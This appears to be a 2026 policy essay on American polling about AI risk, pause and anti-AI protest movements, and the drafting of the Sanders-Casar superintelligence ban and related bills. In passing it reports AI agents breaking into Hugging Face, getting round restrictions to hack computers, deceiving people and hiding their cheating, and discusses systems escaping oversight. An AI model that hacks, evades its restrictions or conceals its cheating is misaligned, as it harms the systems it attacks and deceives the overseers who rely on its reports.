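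The wording of a question can affect poll results as much as missing options can. In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser adds these together and concludes that 73 per cent of Americans believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading, but it is easy to be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27 per cent called human extinction from AI likely. That poll predates the Hugging Face break-in, which may explain a little of the difference, but most of it probably comes from how the questions were worded.

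The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll to accompany its own Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its summary (Future of Life Institute, 2025) leads with the findings that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, questioned 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel, according to its full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It says it selected them all at random, but if the panel members had signed themselves up, a random selection from them would not be a random sample of the public.

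Before giving an overall view, respondents read a description of superhuman AI and rated lists of its benefits and risks. According to the description, many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", so it was not one-sided. Still, respondents had thought about the subject for longer than most voters will.

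The 64 per cent combines 30 per cent who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with about 34 per cent who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. A permanent ban therefore had less than half the support that the headline suggests. The 5 per cent has been interpreted even more loosely. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But 16 per cent of the sample wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Tegmark's 95 per cent must include at least 11 percentage points from this group, as well as people with no clear view.

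Respondents could also support several policies at once. Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until safety is proven. But regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause. Many people evidently agreed with whatever sounded responsible. A legislator who wants to know whether voters prefer a pause to ordinary regulation needs a poll that makes them choose between the two.

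### Too fast, but how much slower?

The most consistent finding is that Americans think AI is moving too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held this view, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 points. Earlier surveys, including Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), found much the same. So did Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, which asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* provides an older baseline.

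| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* | about 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News (use of AI) | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people saying the pace is "too fast", even though only Pew let respondents say they were not sure. Most of those who chose "not sure" would otherwise, it seems, have said the pace was about right or too slow. The majority for "too fast" is therefore fairly solid, and people who disagree with it are less sure of their view.

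The AP-NORC and Future of Life Institute figures are both 64 per cent, but they measure different opinions. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still want companies to build superhuman systems eventually. Quinnipiac's September poll, which offered four statements about what American AI companies should do, gives a better idea of what people want done. Thirty per cent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had also found, a fortnight earlier, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The public is therefore closer to Amodei's position than to the marchers', although the word "evaluated" sets an easier condition for resuming development than most campaigners would accept.

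People also differ in which dangers worry them most. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. A pause on training would help with both if it kept developers from building more dangerous models, but a rule about alignment alone would not address the larger group's concern about human misuse.

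Agreement between the parties may be weakening. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's September figures were 76 and 54 per cent. Some of that change could come from differences in pollster, panel and wording. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a wide gap in September, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious. By then, President Trump had argued against slowing down. If Republican voters are following him, campaigners who attack him over AI may please their supporters but lose votes they need in Congress.

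### What happens when the question names a price

About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. It is hard to imagine many people saying otherwise, since respondents can want safer AI without giving anything up. Questions that include a specific trade-off are more useful.

Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9 per cent opposed. But most Americans already want AI to slow down, so this is hardly a drawback for them. A Fox News poll in December 2025 came closer to testing a real trade-off. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.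 Still, the pollsters did not tell voters that being careful would let China take the lead, so those who chose care did not have to accept that outcome. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents rated competition with China as highly important.

Money makes a bigger difference. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent at $50. Campaigners against data centres can use this result, but it should also worry anyone campaigning for a pause. If $5 a month changes so many minds, support for a pause might fall too once its opponents point to drawbacks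 such as slower growth or a delayed treatment. They would probably start with medicine, since 83 per cent of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's own poll called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

### Worry and votes

Few voters rank AI among their top concerns. In Jain's poll, 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues. Another 25 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. They may think extinction is far off, or that no politician can do anything about it. Two other polls offer some support for the second explanation. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Fox News found that 63 per cent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it. But the Annenberg Public Policy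 Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little about AI.

The November 2026 midterms were the first national elections since the break-in and the staff warnings. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups financed by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. These groups' records are weak evidence about voters, since a group can look successful by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The results may matter more for their effect on what legislators believe.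 A member of Congress who no longer fears the industry's money has one less reason to oppose a safety bill, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

Nearly all this evidence is American, and an international agreement would need support elsewhere. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reported that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about AI's effect on the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), which covered 32 countries, similarly found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Governments in the more excited countries would face less pressure at home to join a pause. Their voters might also suspect that worried rich countries wanted to stop everyone else from catching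 up.

### Letters and lobbying

Open letters are the easiest way to press a demand. The 2023 and 2025 letters collected many signatures, but no developer stopped training because of them.

Lobbyists work on far fewer people. ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, briefs legislators individually and asks them to sign a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is unusual for a small organisation working on an unfamiliar subject, and the group can cite each signatory when it approaches the next legislator. But signing doesn't commit a member to any specific legislative text or vote. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders had gone further by early September 2026, introducing a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

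### Marches, walkouts and blockades

PauseAI is the best-known protest group. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems, overseen by an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, drew five people. A year later its supporters held protests in thirteen countries before an international AI summit in Seoul.

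Protests in London have drawn larger crowds. According to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026. They wanted the companies' chief executives to back a pause publicly. In September some of those executives endorsed pacing, part of what the marchers had asked for. Hundreds marched again with PauseAI UK on the weekend of 21 November. One marcher called for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely. Between the two marches, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic staff warned publicly of human extinction. The reported turnout is not evidence that these events brought many new people to the London marches.

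The walkout on 20 October 2026 aimed to build a broader movement. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, launched in August with founders from climate activism, civil rights organisations and national labour unions. Activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses, demanding a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every site had drawn the same number, the national total would have been around 1,200, about as many as signed the AI company employees' letter in July. Other rallies may well have been bigger, but two dozen is a poor turnout in the city where the industry is concentrated.

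Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* takes the nuclear freeze movement as its model. It credits the million people who filled Central Park in New York in June 1982 with making Washington and Moscow back away from nuclear war. But the treaty that abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles came five years later, and historians can point to other causes. The nuclear freeze was also easier to explain, because people knew what a warhead was, and freezing the number of warheads meant building no more of them. "Freeze AI" could mean freezing training, data centres, new products or all three.

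The walkout's partners would probably answer that question differently. The 18 partners include the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate, National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. On its page, the organiser complains of stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance, as well as the danger of extinction. In San Francisco, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". This breadth brings in members and money that a group concerned only with extinction would struggle to find. It also lets a government satisfy half the coalition with a rule on water or electricity, without restricting AI training.

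Some campaigners have taken more personal risk. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month, demanding that the company stop. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter ones outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi's demand was narrower. He wanted Hassabis to promise publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if other companies did too. The strikes drew press coverage, but neither company stopped.

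Stop AI, founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of work. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. The arrests led to a trial, and in November 2025 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, acting for the defendants, served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a public event. The subpoena brought the group far more attention than the blockades had but did not interrupt OpenAI's work.

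### Resignation

Employees can pressure a company in ways that marchers can't, because it needs their work. On 8 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to do the same in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Training a frontier model depends on a few people with rare skills, so if enough of them left, development would slow even without a law. People who leave can also speak more freely.

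Bengio's advice to leave seems better for capabilities researchers than for the safety staff who are most likely to listen to it. If the careful people left, the others would remain. Hubinger and Marks could describe Anthropic's lack of a plan with such authority because they still worked there, and the July letter had weight because its signatories included people who run the companies. A safety researcher who leaves also gives up access to unreleased models. These objections are much weaker for someone who works on making models more capable, as Coxon did, because their departure removes labour that speeds up the race and takes nothing from the safety team.

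It is hard to know how much the September resignation achieved. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon's posts, but gave other reasons for changing his mind. The effect on the public is just as uncertain. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives. The share answering "more harm" went from 55 to 53 per cent, even though the break-in and the resignation happened between the two polls.

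### Which messages and tactics change minds

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about harms people can already see. Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from the nearer harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Different groups read headlines about catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This suggests that a coalition can use both messages without one undermining the other, though the evidence comes from showing people single headlines.

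How a pollster or campaigner describes a pause has a moderate effect on support for it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used fairly neutral wording in 2023 and estimated that 51 per cent of Americans would support a pause on AI research, with 25 per cent opposed. YouGov had found support of 58 to 61 per cent with its own wordings. These were separate surveys, so wording may not explain the whole gap of 7 to 10 points. A cleaner comparison, cited in the AIMS paper, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which asked the same question in a short and a more detailed form. Support for slowing down was 72 per cent in both, but support for speeding up rose from 8 to 15 per cent with the extra detail. The detail seems to have persuaded some undecided people to favour speeding up without reducing support for slowing down.

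How persuasive a warning is also depends on who gives it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people most trusted university researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, and one in five trusted nobody. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A warning from Bengio should therefore persuade more people than the same warning from Altman.

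The best experiments on disruptive tactics concern causes other than AI. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about or watched protests of varying severity. Extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or damaging property, made observers feel less connected to the protesters and less willing to support their movement. The dilemma is that these actions also attract the most publicity.

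A disruptive group can still help its more moderate allies. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants. When one faction of a movement used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate faction, which looked reasonable by comparison. A faction that only held radical aims brought no such benefit. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, surveying about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The rise was small, and the study had no comparison group to rule out other causes.

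If these results carry over to AI, Stop AI's blockades would hurt Stop AI and modestly help more moderate groups such as PauseAI or ControlAI. The moderate groups would benefit only as long as the public could tell them apart from Stop AI, which may be difficult when most people haven't heard of any of these groups.

### Threats and violence

An attack on a person would probably erase any benefit from radical tactics. Stop AI members feared such an attack in late 2025, after one of the group's leaders said that a co-founder had punched him in a dispute about the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. Members warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and he was still missing in July 2026.

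Stop AI did the right thing by reporting its former member, even though the story was bound to harm the group. The episode also exposes a danger for any movement that warns a few companies may soon kill everyone. Nearly everyone who believes this will write to a legislator or do nothing, but somebody may decide that it justifies violence. Organisers can reduce the risk by committing publicly to nonviolence, excluding people who threaten others and calling the police early, as Stop AI did.

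### Are the protesters advertising the product?

Protest groups rely on the companies' own words, so critics who dismiss the companies' warnings of extinction as marketing can make the same charge against the groups. Five of the seven quotations on the walkout page come from current or former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, including Altman and Amodei.

The public distrusts the companies' leaders and overwhelmingly wants outsiders to set their safety standards, so if the warnings are advertising, they have worked badly. Bengio's call is even harder to explain as promotion, since a company gains nothing when its researchers leave. The charge of self-promotion is more convincing when applied to the remedies that companies favour. Campaigners can quote Amodei on the danger without accepting his proposals for dealing with it.

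## Writing a pause or ban into law

To turn a call to "Freeze AI" into law, drafters have to specify which activity stops, which systems the rule covers, who settles disputed cases, what penalty violators face and what ends the halt. The most ambitious American attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new government department had written rules.

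### The activity that stops

A company can train a model, test it, use it internally, sell access to it or keep the weights. A law covering only sales would not have applied to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. But the ban Sanders and Casar proposed would stop anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a covered system, and would count internal use as deployment, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

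A ban on possession makes sense because whoever holds the weights can run the model again at any time. But a company that finishes a model and then discovers a banned ability in it would already be breaking the law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar evidently expected companies to come forward. Companies would be more likely to do so if the law gave them a period to report a model without penalty. Otherwise, their lawyers might advise them not to test for banned abilities.

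The drafter of a temporary pause also has to specify which stages of development it covers. A rule that covered only pretraining would let a company keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning.

### Counting training compute

The simplest way to say which models a rule covers is to count the arithmetic that goes into training them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which are the model's weights. This gives the usual estimate:

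training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In many current models only some of the parameters work on any given token, so the estimate counts only these active parameters. A model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) active parameters, trained on 3×10^13 (30 trillion) tokens, needs

6 × (2×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban's sponsors define advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold and California's frontier AI law uses one ten times higher, but both laws impose duties on developers without stopping them from training.

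| Rule | Line in FLOP | What happens above the line | Does it cover the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | 10^25 | Development pauses until the new department has issued rules | Yes |

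Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. If so, the bill would pause work on models somewhat smaller than GPT-4, while the 2023 letter asked developers to stop only above GPT-4's level.

A developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data, so it can calculate the training compute before a run begins and know whether the run is legal. This gives more warning than any other legal threshold. An official can check the developer's figure against the number of chips and how long they ran.

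Developers can also plan around the threshold. With the same 30 trillion tokens, a developer could stay just below 10^25 operations by cutting the model to 55 billion active parameters, since 6 × (5.5×10^10) × (3×10^13) = 9.9×10^24. The smaller model would probably be weaker, which is the rule's purpose, but it might still be dangerous.

### Why a compute line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Suppose their improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could match one that would have needed nearly 8×10^25 FLOP when the law passed. A 10^25 FLOP threshold would then permit much more capable models than it did at first.

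The estimate also covers only pretraining, but reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power. California's law includes this later training in its total, and any new law should do the same. Even a complete count of training compute leaves out the computing power used to run the model, which increases when users let it reason for longer or run more copies at once. The Hugging Face incident involved more than 1,000 agents, but the training compute would have been the same with only one.

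A developer can also save compute by training a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of these answers would take only 1.2×10^24 FLOP, well below all three thresholds. The small model might not match the stronger one, but this figure excludes the compute used to train the stronger model.

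A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will train models above 10^25 FLOP for routine purposes. An agency could lower the threshold to cover efficient models or raise it to exempt harmless ones, but it could not do both. Compute is therefore a good way to decide which developers must notify the government and submit to testing. As the only boundary, it may be good enough for a pause of a year or so but is less suitable for a long ban.

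### "Match or exceed", or only "exceed"

The permanent part of the Sanders-Casar bill applies to systems based on what they can do. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Reports of the bill itself give a higher threshold. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability.

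The early wording would probably have covered current frontier models. A system only had to match human performance on a broad range of tasks, which need not mean most tasks. Today's models write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems at least as well as most people do. The companies might have struggled to argue otherwise. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman had said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence.

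Under the later wording, whether a model is illegal depends on which humans the court compares it with and how it counts the tasks. A model might beat the average adult at 70 of 100 listed cognitive tasks but the best specialist at only 20. It would be an illegal superintelligence if the court used the average adult, but far from one if it used the best specialist. A drafter could fix this by naming the comparison group and having an agency publish the tasks, though developers would then train their models to stay just under the limit.

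The phrase "match or exceed" does less harm in a law with milder consequences. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a 2025 Senate bill, describes a federal programme that would assess systems able to match or exceed human cognition across most domains, work autonomously for long periods and possibly modify themselves to escape control. If the programme assessed a harmless model by mistake, the developer would lose some time, but nobody would go to prison.

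The Sanders-Casar bill also counts as superintelligence any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what people fear, but no laboratory can test for it directly. A British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, relies on this kind of definition alone. It covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or "circumvent" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. A brilliant mathematical system with no such powers would be legal, but an agent that merely hid its hacking from the police might be covered. ControlAI has also backed an amendment on emergency shutdown with a narrower definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system would have to be able to escape human oversight, compromise national security and "upend international stability".

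### The list of dangerous traits

Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban precursors to superintelligence, meaning any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill lists six of these characteristics and that a system needs only one to be banned. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

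Today's frontier models have at least some of these traits. The sponsors said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

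| Trait | Do current frontier models have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Probably, since they already do part of this work with little supervision |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, as OpenAI's agents did in July |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, since the same agents tried to hide their cheating |
| Giving uplift to weapons design | Depends on how much help counts as uplift |
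| Modifying its own functions | Depends on whether rewriting its own instructions counts, or only changing its weights |

If nearly every frontier model has a banned trait, the permanent ban covers nearly everything the temporary pause is supposed to cover. When the pause ended, companies could resume only with models that were unable to deceive anyone or speed up AI research, and nobody knows how to make a frontier model like that. Casar seems to have intended something milder. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. But fairly small models can deceive people too, so without a minimum level of ability, the list of banned traits could also cover models far below the frontier.

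Reason objects that the bill punishes developers for what a system could do, not for any harm it has done. That alone is a weak objection, because laws already forbid people to keep certain explosives or pathogens at home whether or not anyone has been hurt. But those laws work because they name the substance and a chemist can test for it, while a trait such as deception comes in degrees and appears only under some conditions. A usable list of traits would state how much of each is too much, on which test, and with which safeguards running.

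ControlAI's draft handles this somewhat better by regulating changes in ability. It names four precursor skills: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The government would prescribe precautions against any material improvement in these skills, including filtering the training data and not rewarding the skills during training. A developer who ignored the precautions without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence. This would roughly freeze the skills at their current level, so today's models would not become illegal merely for having them. The draft leaves the meaning of "material" to the judgement of someone with relevant expertise, which will produce disputes, but an expert can at least compare a new model with the previous one.

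### Who decides, and who goes to prison

The Sanders-Casar bill would eventually give most decisions to a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Stan adds that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The plans matter because approval before public deployment would come too late to prevent an accident during testing. The pause would start at once, but the department does not exist yet, so until it is set up, a developer unsure whether a model had a banned trait would have no regulator to ask.

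Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the firm. The criminal penalties apply to people who break the law recklessly as well as those who do so intentionally.

ControlAI's draft is harsher still, with a maximum sentence of life in prison for building superintelligence. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would normally order the weights destroyed. The draft does define recklessness. The work must have carried a substantial risk of leading towards superintelligence, and the person must have ignored that risk or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. But the court would presume a substantial risk wherever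 the work had materially improved a precursor skill, so the outcome would again depend heavily on the experts. These offences also bind the Crown, so government projects would not be exempt.

Long prison sentences suit a clear rule, such as a limit of 10^25 operations, because nobody performs that many by accident. They suit a vague test less well, such as whether work "could lead to" superintelligence. Cautious researchers would avoid useful work, including safety research on models that deceive, while bolder ones would risk prosecution. American judges can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids. It would be better to reserve prison for people who knowingly cross a measurable line or hide what they are doing, and to use fines and orders to stop work when deciding whether someone broke the rule requires judgement.

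### Stopping the buildings

Six months earlier, in March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres without requiring any judgement about a model. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid, both of which are typical of buildings made for AI chips.

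Inspectors can find a large building more easily than a dangerous ability in a model. But the Act lets existing data centres keep training models. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, manages perhaps 4×10^14 useful operations a second in a real training run and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. A 20-megawatt data centre, which is at the Act's power limit, could run about 14,000 of them and perform 10^25 operations in roughly three weeks. That is enough to train a model that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would classify as advanced, and newer chips would do it faster. A construction moratorium would slow the growth of computing power over several years, but it wouldn't pause frontier training.

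The Act's enforcement provisions are also light. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the Act sets no fine or prison term. It has not become law.

By March 2026 more than 100 local communities had enacted data centre moratoriums and 12 states were considering their own, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. New York's later one-year order applies only above 50 megawatts, so a 30-megawatt site that the Sanders bill would stop could still be built there. These measures can protect a town's water and electricity supply, but they do little to limit AI capabilities while a developer can build in the next county.

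The same problem exists between countries. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium approach "idiocy" in March because he thought China would move faster. Sanders's answer was to ban American firms from exporting computing hardware for large-scale AI work to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the moratorium. Those laws include rules on consumers' electricity bills and union jobs in data centres, so the ban would at first cut off almost every country, including allies. It would put pressure on governments that depend on American chips, but it would also give them a strong reason to buy other chips or develop their own. An agreement between governments would address the problem directly, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft of one.

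### When work can start again

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Outsiders could check the staffing fairly easily, but neither condition requires anyone to show that advanced AI is safe. A president could also manipulate the conditions, either by rushing out a few minimal rules to end the pause or by leaving a post empty to prolong it. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the issues the rules must cover and letting a court decide whether they do.

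The data centre Act sets much harder conditions. Congress would first have to pass laws under which the government approves AI products before release, policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and new data centres neither raise consumers' bills nor harm the environment. People could dispute whether a law achieves all that, so Sanders added that one of these laws must expressly end the moratorium. Congress would then decide whether the conditions had been met, and the end of the moratorium would be clear. The halt might last a very long time, because Congress has passed so little AI legislation.

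The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets the most demanding conditions: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Sanders quotes both in the introductory findings of the data centre Act. He does not use either as a legal test, though either could become one with some work.

Judging scientific consensus requires choosing the scientists, the question and the level of agreement. A law might order a survey of researchers who have published on machine learning or AI safety, asking each for the probability of a catastrophe if a company trained a particular system with particular safeguards. Work might resume once 90 per cent of them put it below one in a thousand. These numbers are only an example, but the law needs some, because "safely" could otherwise mean almost anything. The people with the best information work for the companies and own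 shares in them, so the survey should report their answers separately. The field is far from consensus by any such test. The draft international agreement notes that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent.

Polls are a poor test of public consent, because the answers change with the wording, and whoever commissions the poll can choose the wording. A vote in the legislature, held after the scientists have reported, would be better. It happens on a known date, and voters can punish members who make the wrong decision. But a legislative vote wouldn't give a say to people in other countries, who would face the same risk.

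The drafter also has to decide what happens if nobody acts. A pause with an end date lapses unless its supporters win a second vote. If the purpose is to put the burden of proof on developers, the pause should instead last until a condition is met, because developers then have to make the case for ending it. Legislators who worry about a pause lasting forever could require themselves to vote on it every year or two.

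### Companies' own promises to stop

Several developers have already said they would stop under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes three of these promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they advanced faster than its safeguards. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate without adequate protections.

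The sponsors complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in response to the embarrassing break-in. But promises of this kind are supposed to work before the damage happens.

The companies can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had committed to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Both changes are understandable, since a company that stops alone may only let a competitor take the lead, but they make the promises least dependable when competition is closest.

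Even if a promise stays the same, someone has to decide when it applies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a good example from Anthropic, whose July 2026 policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets the threshold if its AI capabilities are advancing, or it expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Within days METR, where Cotra works, published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI. Cotra, who did not work on that report, concluded that the company had already met the threshold.

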